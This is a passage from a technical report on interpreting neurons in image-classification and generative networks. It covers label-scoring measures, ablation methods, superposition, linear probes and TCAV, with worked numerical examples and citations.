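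A lower threshold finds more butterflies. The unit's informedness reaches 0.82 at its best threshold, which would follow, for example, from a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. With those assumed rates, the counts would be roughly:

| | Above threshold | Below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,140 | 100 | 1,241 |
| Other images | 72,000 | 648,300 | 720,295 |

The unit would detect nearly all the Monarchs, but more than 98% of the images above the threshold would show something else. Only one image in 581 shows a Monarch, so even a small error rate on the other images produces far more false positives than there are Monarch images.

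Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for this unit. This figure is the share of above-threshold images that are not Monarchs, which is one minus the precision. Their methods section instead defines the term as the share of non-Monarch images above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate, but if that were above 99%, informedness could not exceed 0.01. One minus the precision was at least 96% for every unit they tested in AlexNet.

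They also criticise a measure that subtracts a unit's mean activation on all other images from its mean on the class, then divides by the sum of the two means. If only one image activates a unit, and it is a picture of a butterfly, the unit gets a perfect score of 1 for butterflies, even though it misses every other butterfly. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

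Finally, they tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. In VGG-16, the unit with the highest precision had an IoU of 0.15, and 53 of its top 100 images showed buses. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses in its top 100 images, while another unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. So greater overlap with outlined buses did not reliably mean that a unit's strongest activations came from buses.

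### What deserves the name "detector"

Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends partly on how "object detector" is defined. The strictest definition would require every image of the object to activate the unit more than any other image does. They suggest it would be more reasonable to require a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

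The second half of that standard depends on the collection of images as well as the unit. If half of the photographs showed Monarchs, the same threshold and assumed rates would give a precision of 90%, and unit 1199 would easily meet the standard. The airplane unit's precision also depends on the images. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the Monarch unit's. If both of its underlying rates were 85.6%, and every ImageNet class had the same number of images, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show airplanes.

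The standard also judges a single unit on a job that the network spreads across many. Later layers combine hundreds of units, and a few that are individually unreliable can be much more reliable together. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this in another scene classifier. Three neurons labeled "skyscraper" each fired on between 52% and 70% of images without skyscrapers. All three fired together on only 29% of those images, but on 95% of images with skyscrapers. If their errors were independent, they would have fired together on about 20% of the images without skyscrapers, so they share some false alarms but far from all.

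But Gale and colleagues are right about the problem with treating a single neuron as a detector. Dalal and colleagues make this mistake. They found that a "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without buffets, and inferred that at most about 12.4% of its detections at that threshold are wrong. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 photographs show buffets. Even if the neuron detected 84% of them, its hit rate at a lower threshold, it would produce about 8 hits and 123 false alarms, so 94% of its detections would be wrong.

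A high hit rate can be just as misleading. In the same network, the neuron labeled "central reservation" fired on 95.5% of pictures of central reservations, but also on 85% of the other pictures.

It seems fairest to call units like 150 and 1199 evidence for a concept. With the assumed rates above, the Monarch unit is about nine times as likely to exceed its threshold on a Monarch as on another image. This is useful to a network that can combine it with other evidence, but far too weak to identify a rare butterfly alone. Anyone who calls a unit a "detector" should report its hit rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold, and how common the concept is in the images they expect the network to process.

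### Neurons that need more than one concept

Some false alarms may come from the label rather than the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pets. It sees six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the first three. Four possible labels then score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
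|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot tell "pet" from "animal", which is too general. The hit rate cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. IoU gets all four right. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity instead of the other way round.)

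If the list of concepts did not include "pet", Network Dissection would label the neuron "dog" and count the cat as a false alarm. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas searched instead for logical combinations of concepts, such as "dog OR cat", which would score 1 here. Combinations can also use AND and NOT, as in "water AND NOT blue". Allowing longer formulas as well as single concepts can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged, so part of any improvement may come just from having more formulas to choose from.

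Logical formulas also treat a neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that this loses too much information. They measured how much each neuron in ResNet-50 affected the network's output on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. A label that fits only the strongest activations therefore leaves out most of the neuron's effect.

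Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. With invented weights, its description might be:

predicted activation = 3 × P(snow) + 1 × P(dog)

Here P(snow) is the probability that the picture contains snow. A ski slope with P(snow) = 0.9 and no dog gets 2.7, and a dog on a lawn with P(dog) = 0.9 gets 0.9. The formula "snow OR dog" would give both pictures the same value, and a label based on the top images would leave out dogs.

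To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each concept was to appear in each image. They fitted a regression with few non-zero weights, then added concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each improved the prediction enough. They tested the result on images they had not used for fitting, using a different version of SigLIP to estimate the probabilities.

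For ResNet-50, the predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for labels from CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Even at 0.38, the description accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's activation with the predicted one, the network's output was only slightly closer to normal than when they used the neuron's average activation for every image. On a scale where the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, their method scored 0.07.

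They think most of the remaining gap exists because many neurons have no simple description, though the estimates of which concepts are present are also imperfect.

### Testing labels with generated images

A free-form description of a neuron may have no labelled images to test it against. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests such descriptions with generated images, a method Zaigrajew and colleagues later used for LINE. The score, called the AUROC, is the probability that a generated image of the described concept activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

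Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on hidden neurons in six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage here because it chooses labels by maximising the same kind of score. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. Its low scores may partly reflect the limits of the image generator, since some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" or "nothing", are hard to turn into a useful picture.

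In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generated pictures to score a neuron's labels and reject weak ones. A label's score is the share of its pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" scored 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although both labels came from the images that activated the neuron most. For ResNet-50, their labels averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. Part of this lead comes from discarding labels that score below average before calculating the final figure. Without that step, their method averaged 73%.

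Their measure counts only how often the generated pictures activate the neuron, so a neuron that fired on almost any generated picture would pass with almost any label. CoSy detects this problem by comparing the neuron's response to generated pictures with its response to ordinary photographs. Neither test reliably detects a label that is too specific. If a neuron responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it just as well as pictures of cats in general, and "black cat" will get a high score.

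### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of failure into two checks on the measures. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels for a neuron's correct concept, which imitates a concept that is too specific. In the other, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which imitates a concept that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

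Some measures barely change when many of a concept's labels are missing, as the Monarch unit shows. Suppose someone deletes the label from half of the Monarch photographs. The hit rate on the half still labeled remains about 0.92. The other half now count as non-Monarchs, which adds about 570 false alarms to the existing 72,000 and raises the false-positive rate from 0.100 to 0.101. Informedness therefore barely changes, but precision falls from 1.6% to 0.8%.

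Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and five passed both checks: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two that combine precision with the hit rate. When half of the labels were missing, CoSy's main score fell noticeably for only 53% of neurons. Measures that use only the images with the highest activations failed the other check because they cannot detect labels that are too general.

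A measure that fails a check can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels for neurons with known concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy, in the form that Bau and colleagues used for the airplane unit, had failed the check for missing labels but scored 0.81, the same as IoU.

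Even correlation depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect labels on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, where Oikarinen and Weng had reported 0.19. Both used a version of SigLIP to judge whether an image matched a label, but Oikarinen and Weng first converted its scores into probabilities, which may explain much of the difference. The choice of test can also change which labeling method ranks higher. In two networks that classify scenes, LINE's labels scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect's on generated pictures but correlated less with activations on ordinary photographs.

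A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in a common test of descriptions of a language model's features, which here are directions that a second network finds in the model's activations. A language model reads a feature's description and a short passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. The marks show where the feature was strongly active in genuine examples, while the software places them at random in decoys.

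The software also marks more words in the decoys, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the other passages. Chen wrote a rule that doesn't use the description and outputs "yes" unless the number of marks matches the number in the decoys. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that used the descriptions. Chen had to supply the decoys' number in advance, but a version of the rule that calculated it from the marked passages was still more accurate than the language models on another 500 features, at 90.2% compared with 84.4%.

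Chen did not find that the language models' scores depended on this shortcut, or that it changed which features ranked highest. But a rule that doesn't use the descriptions can score above 84%, so that score alone is not strong evidence for them. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every result, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On passages cut at random positions, which lack the shortcuts, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' real activations when it was given the correct descriptions, and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones.

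## Testing whether the network uses the neuron

A neuron can score well on all of these measures even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Researchers can test for this with ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the image, usually zero.

### Choosing a replacement and a measure

Suppose a unit detects beds. Its activation is 10 on the one photograph in ten that shows a bed, and 0 on the rest. There are three common replacements:

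- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 on every image. Bed photographs lose their signal, and nothing changes for the others.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average, which is 1. The unit never takes this value on its own.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another image, picked at random. Bed photographs usually get a 0, but one in ten of the other photographs gets a 10, which is a false sign of a bed.

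All three remove the information about beds, but they replace it with different things. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the first two in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and found that mean ablation did more damage. This may be because many units, as in the bed example, are at zero on most images, so the later layers often receive zeros from them. Zero ablation can do more damage in transformers, the design behind language models and many newer image networks, where every component adds its output to a shared running total. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, and that a cut-down model needed more components to keep working under it.

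Researchers also have to choose which effect to measure. They can use accuracy over all classes, accuracy on one class, or the score (logit) that the network gives a class before it picks an answer. Scores pick up effects too small to change any answer. But transformers rescale their activations, which can hide a change in the scores even when the answer changes. For this reason, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses scores for convolutional networks and accuracy for transformers.

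Finally, researchers should rank units on one set of images and test them on another. Suppose that none of a layer's 512 units matters for some class, but removing any one of them changes the network's answer on five of the class's 100 images. Each change is equally likely to cause an error or fix one. For one unit in 32, or about 16 units, all five changes will be errors. Removing any one of these units will seem to lower accuracy on the class by five percentage points, but on new images it will have no effect on average.

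### The ski-resort units

Bau and colleagues applied this procedure to the scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. They zeroed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn, without retraining the network, and ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images. Then they removed groups of units and measured accuracy on held-out images. For a single class, they used balanced accuracy at telling that class from all the others, so chance is 50%.

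The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Ski resort | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units would cut that to 28%, and removing 20 would cut it to 7%. Accuracy over all classes hardly changes, so the damage is limited to a few classes.

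The other classes show the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced balanced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. The units that best matched a nameable concept tended to be important for many classes.

An experiment without ablation supports the ranking obtained by ablation. Bau and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a ski resort that were too small for a person to notice but caused the network to classify it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa units rose. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units that changed most were those ranked in the ablation tests as important for the old or new class.

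The 77.7% result shows only that 20 units in one layer are nearly enough to recognize ski resorts when every earlier layer is intact. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a harsher test that keeps only selected features throughout the network. This made the output about as bad as removing everything. Restoring the most active 3–4% of the other features brought the output nearly back to normal, but only if the selected features were also present. When a random selection of the same size replaced them, the output never recovered.

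### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that generates images, a unit's effect is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. A "tree unit" in a generator is active where a tree is about to appear.

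Researchers took an image generator trained on photographs of churches and zeroed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to produce trees.

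They then did the reverse with 20 door units, setting each to a high value at one place in the picture. On a building, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the building. This worked especially well on top of an existing window, but almost never on a tree or in the sky. What the units produce therefore depends on their surroundings. An earlier paper, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), suggests that later layers can suppress a door in the wrong place, but doesn't establish how. Twenty units may also be too few to outweigh all the others that are signalling sky.

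That paper measures a set of units by its average causal effect, which is the average area of the object with the units forced on, minus the average area with them forced off. If trees cover 30% of the tested area with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 points. The paper also adjusts for how common the object is. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units per object erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. A simpler explanation is that 20 units were not enough, since the researchers had counted 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables in a single layer of a dining room generator.

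The same paper has a good example of a control. People looked through the pictures that activated each unit most and flagged 20 units associated with visible flaws. Removing these units improved the pictures' score for similarity to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random removals.

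### The dispute over selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues had found little evidence that networks rely more on selective units. They scored each unit with a class selectivity index, the measure of mean activations that Gale and colleagues later criticised. A unit that averages 6 on Labradors, its best class, and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. They then zeroed units and recorded how much the network's overall error grew. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, mainly because of the early layers. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

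Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy on each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

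Among 365 classes, the worst result will look bad by chance, even if the removed unit does nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer, and found that this harmed the worst-affected class less than removing single units did.

Most of the disagreement arises because overall accuracy averages over all 365 classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 23/365, or 0.06 points. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy falls by a full point, about 16 times as much, even though such a unit would not count as a concept detector. Measuring a unit's importance by overall accuracy therefore almost inevitably makes unselective units look more important. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective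 units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more, and they describe the two sets of results as compatible.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to ablation itself, because it removes a unit from a network that was trained to have it. They wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity:

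loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained to sort small images into 200 classes, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to 51.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

The network's selectivity might have moved from single units to combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination in each layer. Its selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same at every setting. Detectors for whole objects are most common in these layers.

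Meta AI (2020), where both of them worked, argued that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. It compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. This conclusion goes too far, because a part can matter in one system even if another system works without it. The engine moves a petrol car, even though electric cars don't need one. Likewise, a network trained without selective units is weak evidence about what the bed unit does in a network that has one.

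The index also measures selectivity for classes, not for concepts. Beds appear in bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so a perfect bed detector would have only moderate selectivity for any one of them. Penalising class selectivity therefore doesn't rule out such a unit. Morcos and colleagues had cautioned that they had not measured selectivity for features.

The effect of removing selective units also depends on their depth in the network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, removed units from ResNet-50s. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers harmed the network only if the penalty applied during the first pass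 through the training images. The selective units in those early and middle layers seem to be mostly left over from early training.

Selectivity is still not a reliable guide to whether the network uses a neuron. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a network that fills in hidden parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. They ran the network on noisy scenes while resetting chosen neurons to the values they had on clean versions of those scenes. Resetting the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the results slightly worse. Resetting 64 others, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44% of the quality lost to speckle on new scenes. Resetting random sets of 64 neurons recovered at most 5%.

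### How a dog head is assembled

Ablation can show that a unit matters without showing how the network uses it, so researchers look at the weights between layers to find out. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In a convolutional network, each pair of neurons has a small grid of weights, which also shows where the earlier feature has to be to excite or inhibit the later neuron.

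Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers of InceptionV1. The network has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other at each stage, and both feed into later neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

With invented weights of 1 and −1, and a ReLU after each sum, the circuit works like this:

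left-facing head = left-facing parts − right-facing parts
right-facing head = right-facing parts − left-facing parts
dog head = left-facing head + right-facing head

If the left-facing parts have an activation of 3 and the right-facing parts 0, the first line gives 3, the second gives 0 and the total is 3. A right-facing dog gives the same total. If both kinds of parts have an activation of 3 in the same place, they cancel and the total is 0. The circuit therefore responds to parts facing either direction, but much less to a mix of both.

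The grids of weights also show that neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the two sides merge, the areas of positive weight stretch in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

This is some evidence that the dog-head detectors respond to more than fur or snouts. A fur-texture detector would gain little from separate left-facing and right-facing pathways. Snouts also face left or right, but a pure snout detector would not depend on the position of the neck.

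But weights show only what a neuron *can* do to the next one. If the earlier neuron is rarely active, even a large weight has little effect. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct routes from parts of the head to the final detectors, which bypass the left and right pathways. *Zoom In* describes a plan to test the circuit by editing its weights but does not report such a test. Weights are also harder to interpret when neurons have several meanings. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

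### Backups, counterweights and abnormal values

Ablation can make an important unit look useless when other units detect the same thing. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selective units looked unimportant when removed one at a time. When they removed many units together, however, they found signs that selectivity helps.

Training can encourage this redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to any class, while removing units from the previous layer did more. Transformers also have a lot of redundancy. According to *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), image transformers stay accurate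 with 30–50% of their feed-forward neurons removed at random. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding backup components in language models by removing the main components first, then looking for others whose removal now does more damage than it did before.

Later layers can also offset the effect of a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of a language model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already there in the intact model, rather than a response to the removal. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score, and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one added. The score is 3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3, and an ablation test understates the component's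 direct contribution of 10 even though nothing has been repaired.

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of a unit when the replacement value caused it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a resampled value. Most of the damage in the usual tests therefore came from the replacement value.

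Nobody has published the same comparison for the ski-resort units. Zero is a more natural value in that network, but it isn't neutral, because a snow unit is normally at zero when there is no snow. Zeroing it on a photograph of a ski slope therefore withholds evidence of snow and also gives the later layers the same signal as a picture without snow. The fall from 81.4% to 64.0% probably includes both effects.

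## Finding concepts spread across many neurons

Some neurons respond to several different things, so no single label fits them. Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If researchers label it "cat", its responses to cars count as false alarms. If they set its output to zero, they remove evidence about cars as well as cats.

Olah and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to both cats and cars, "not some subtle shared feature". The images that optimisation produces for it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A layout common to cats' faces and car fronts, such as two round shapes above a horizontal bar, would not explain these images. Legs have no pair of round shapes, and whiskers would not increase the activation of a neuron that responded only to the layout. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for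 the curve detectors, because it comes mainly from visualisations. A more direct test would be to edit the whiskers out of photographs of cats and see whether the activation falls.

The network can separate two things before it mixes them like this, so the mixing doesn't seem to come from confusing them. In layer 4c, one neuron detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

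### Three concepts in two neurons

In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to keep track of cats, cars and boats. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

These neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. A picture of a cat sets them to (1, 0). The next layer computes a reading for each concept by taking the dot product of these activations with the concept's direction. For "cat" this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For "car" it gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and for "boat" it also gives −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, since the picture shows neither a car nor a boat. A ReLU in the next layer sets them to zero, so the final readings are correct.

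The scheme fails when several concepts appear at once, because their directions add up and partly cancel:

| Picture shows | Two neurons | Cat | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether this matters depends on how often it happens. If each concept appears independently in one picture in 100, about 1% of the pictures that show any of them show more than one. The 120-degree scheme's squared error, added up over the three concepts, then averages about 0.00015 per picture. Giving cats and cars a neuron each and ignoring boats, always guessing 0.01 for them, has an average error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. But if each concept appears in half of all pictures, the 120-degree scheme has an error of 0.56, while ignoring boats and always guessing 0.5 for them has an error of 0.25.

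Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to squeeze a list of concept strengths, x, into fewer neurons and then recover it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and b holds one constant per concept. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance. With five concepts and two neurons, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how often they were absent. When all the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Neighbouring directions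 in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so some of the interference is positive and the ReLU alone doesn't remove it. A slightly negative b removes most of it.

Concepts tended to get opposite directions if they never occurred together and perpendicular directions if they always did. This is consistent with the car signal among the dog neurons, since cars and dogs rarely fill the same patch of a photograph. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers have much more room for concepts. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

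### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it. There are others.

A layer may have enough neurons for all its concepts and still mix them. Suppose cats have the direction (1, 0.5) and cars have (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both look polysemantic. But there are only two concepts, and a fixed formula recovers each of them exactly:

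cat = (first neuron − 0.5 × second neuron) / 0.75

This works even when the picture shows a cat and a car together. In superposition, no fixed weighted sum can recover every concept exactly, and the network has to rely on only a few concepts being present at once.

A neuron may also respond to one thing that the observer doesn't recognise at first, as unit 406 did with tilted circles. Finally, different levels of a neuron's activation could represent different concepts, which a direction can't describe.

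Researchers can use a simple method to split a polysemantic neuron without deciding among these explanations. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They grouped the images by how similar the whole layer's activations were and discarded outliers and groups of fewer than five. They then averaged the activations within each remaining group and scaled each average to a standard length to get a direction. For neuron 35, this gave one direction for apples and another for sports fields. Three images of nets formed a group too small to keep.

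Eight people then tried to spot an image from another group among images from one direction, and they were right every time. But the number of concepts found depends on a threshold the researcher sets. Neuron 1, for example, responds to underwater scenes. At one threshold it has separate directions for scuba divers and for scenes such as coral, and at a higher threshold it has a single direction for both. The method also starts from the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so it would miss a concept that activates many neurons weakly and none strongly.

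### Linear probes

With labelled examples, researchers can look for a concept in the whole layer at once. A linear probe gives every neuron a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the weighted sum. For example, with the activations 0.67, 1.57 and 0 from this report's first worked example, and invented weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and b = 0.5, w·h + b = 1.34 − 1.57 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.27, which gives a probability of 57%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the network unchanged. Each concept needs its own set of examples with yes-or-no labels.

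*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Each probe used softmax(Wh + b), which computes one weighted sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio trained such probes at successive depths of a ResNet-50 to predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last.

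The later layers can't contain more information about the class than the pixels do, because the network computes them from the pixels. The falling error means that each block makes this information easier to extract with a weighted sum. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the concept, either. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probes can also memorise their training examples. Some early layers of Inception v3 have millions of activations per image, enough for a probe to fit meaningless labels. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number, and recommend measuring the error on new images. Probes need further controls when the label is an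 outcome instead of an object.

### Testing a direction's effect on a class

A probe does not show whether the network's answer depends on the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended probing to test this. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), can test, for example, whether a network's "zebra" answer depends on the concept of stripes.

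1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart in one layer.
2. Take the direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
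4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

The third step uses the gradient, which lists how much the class score changes per unit of change in each neuron:

sensitivity = gradient · v

Suppose the gradient on one photograph is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14, so moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The method needs examples of the concept and of the class, but nobody has to mark which zebra photographs show stripes. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

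Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. With 500 repetitions, even a small difference from 0.5 can pass if it is consistent. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect either, because it counts a tiny positive sensitivity as much as a large one.

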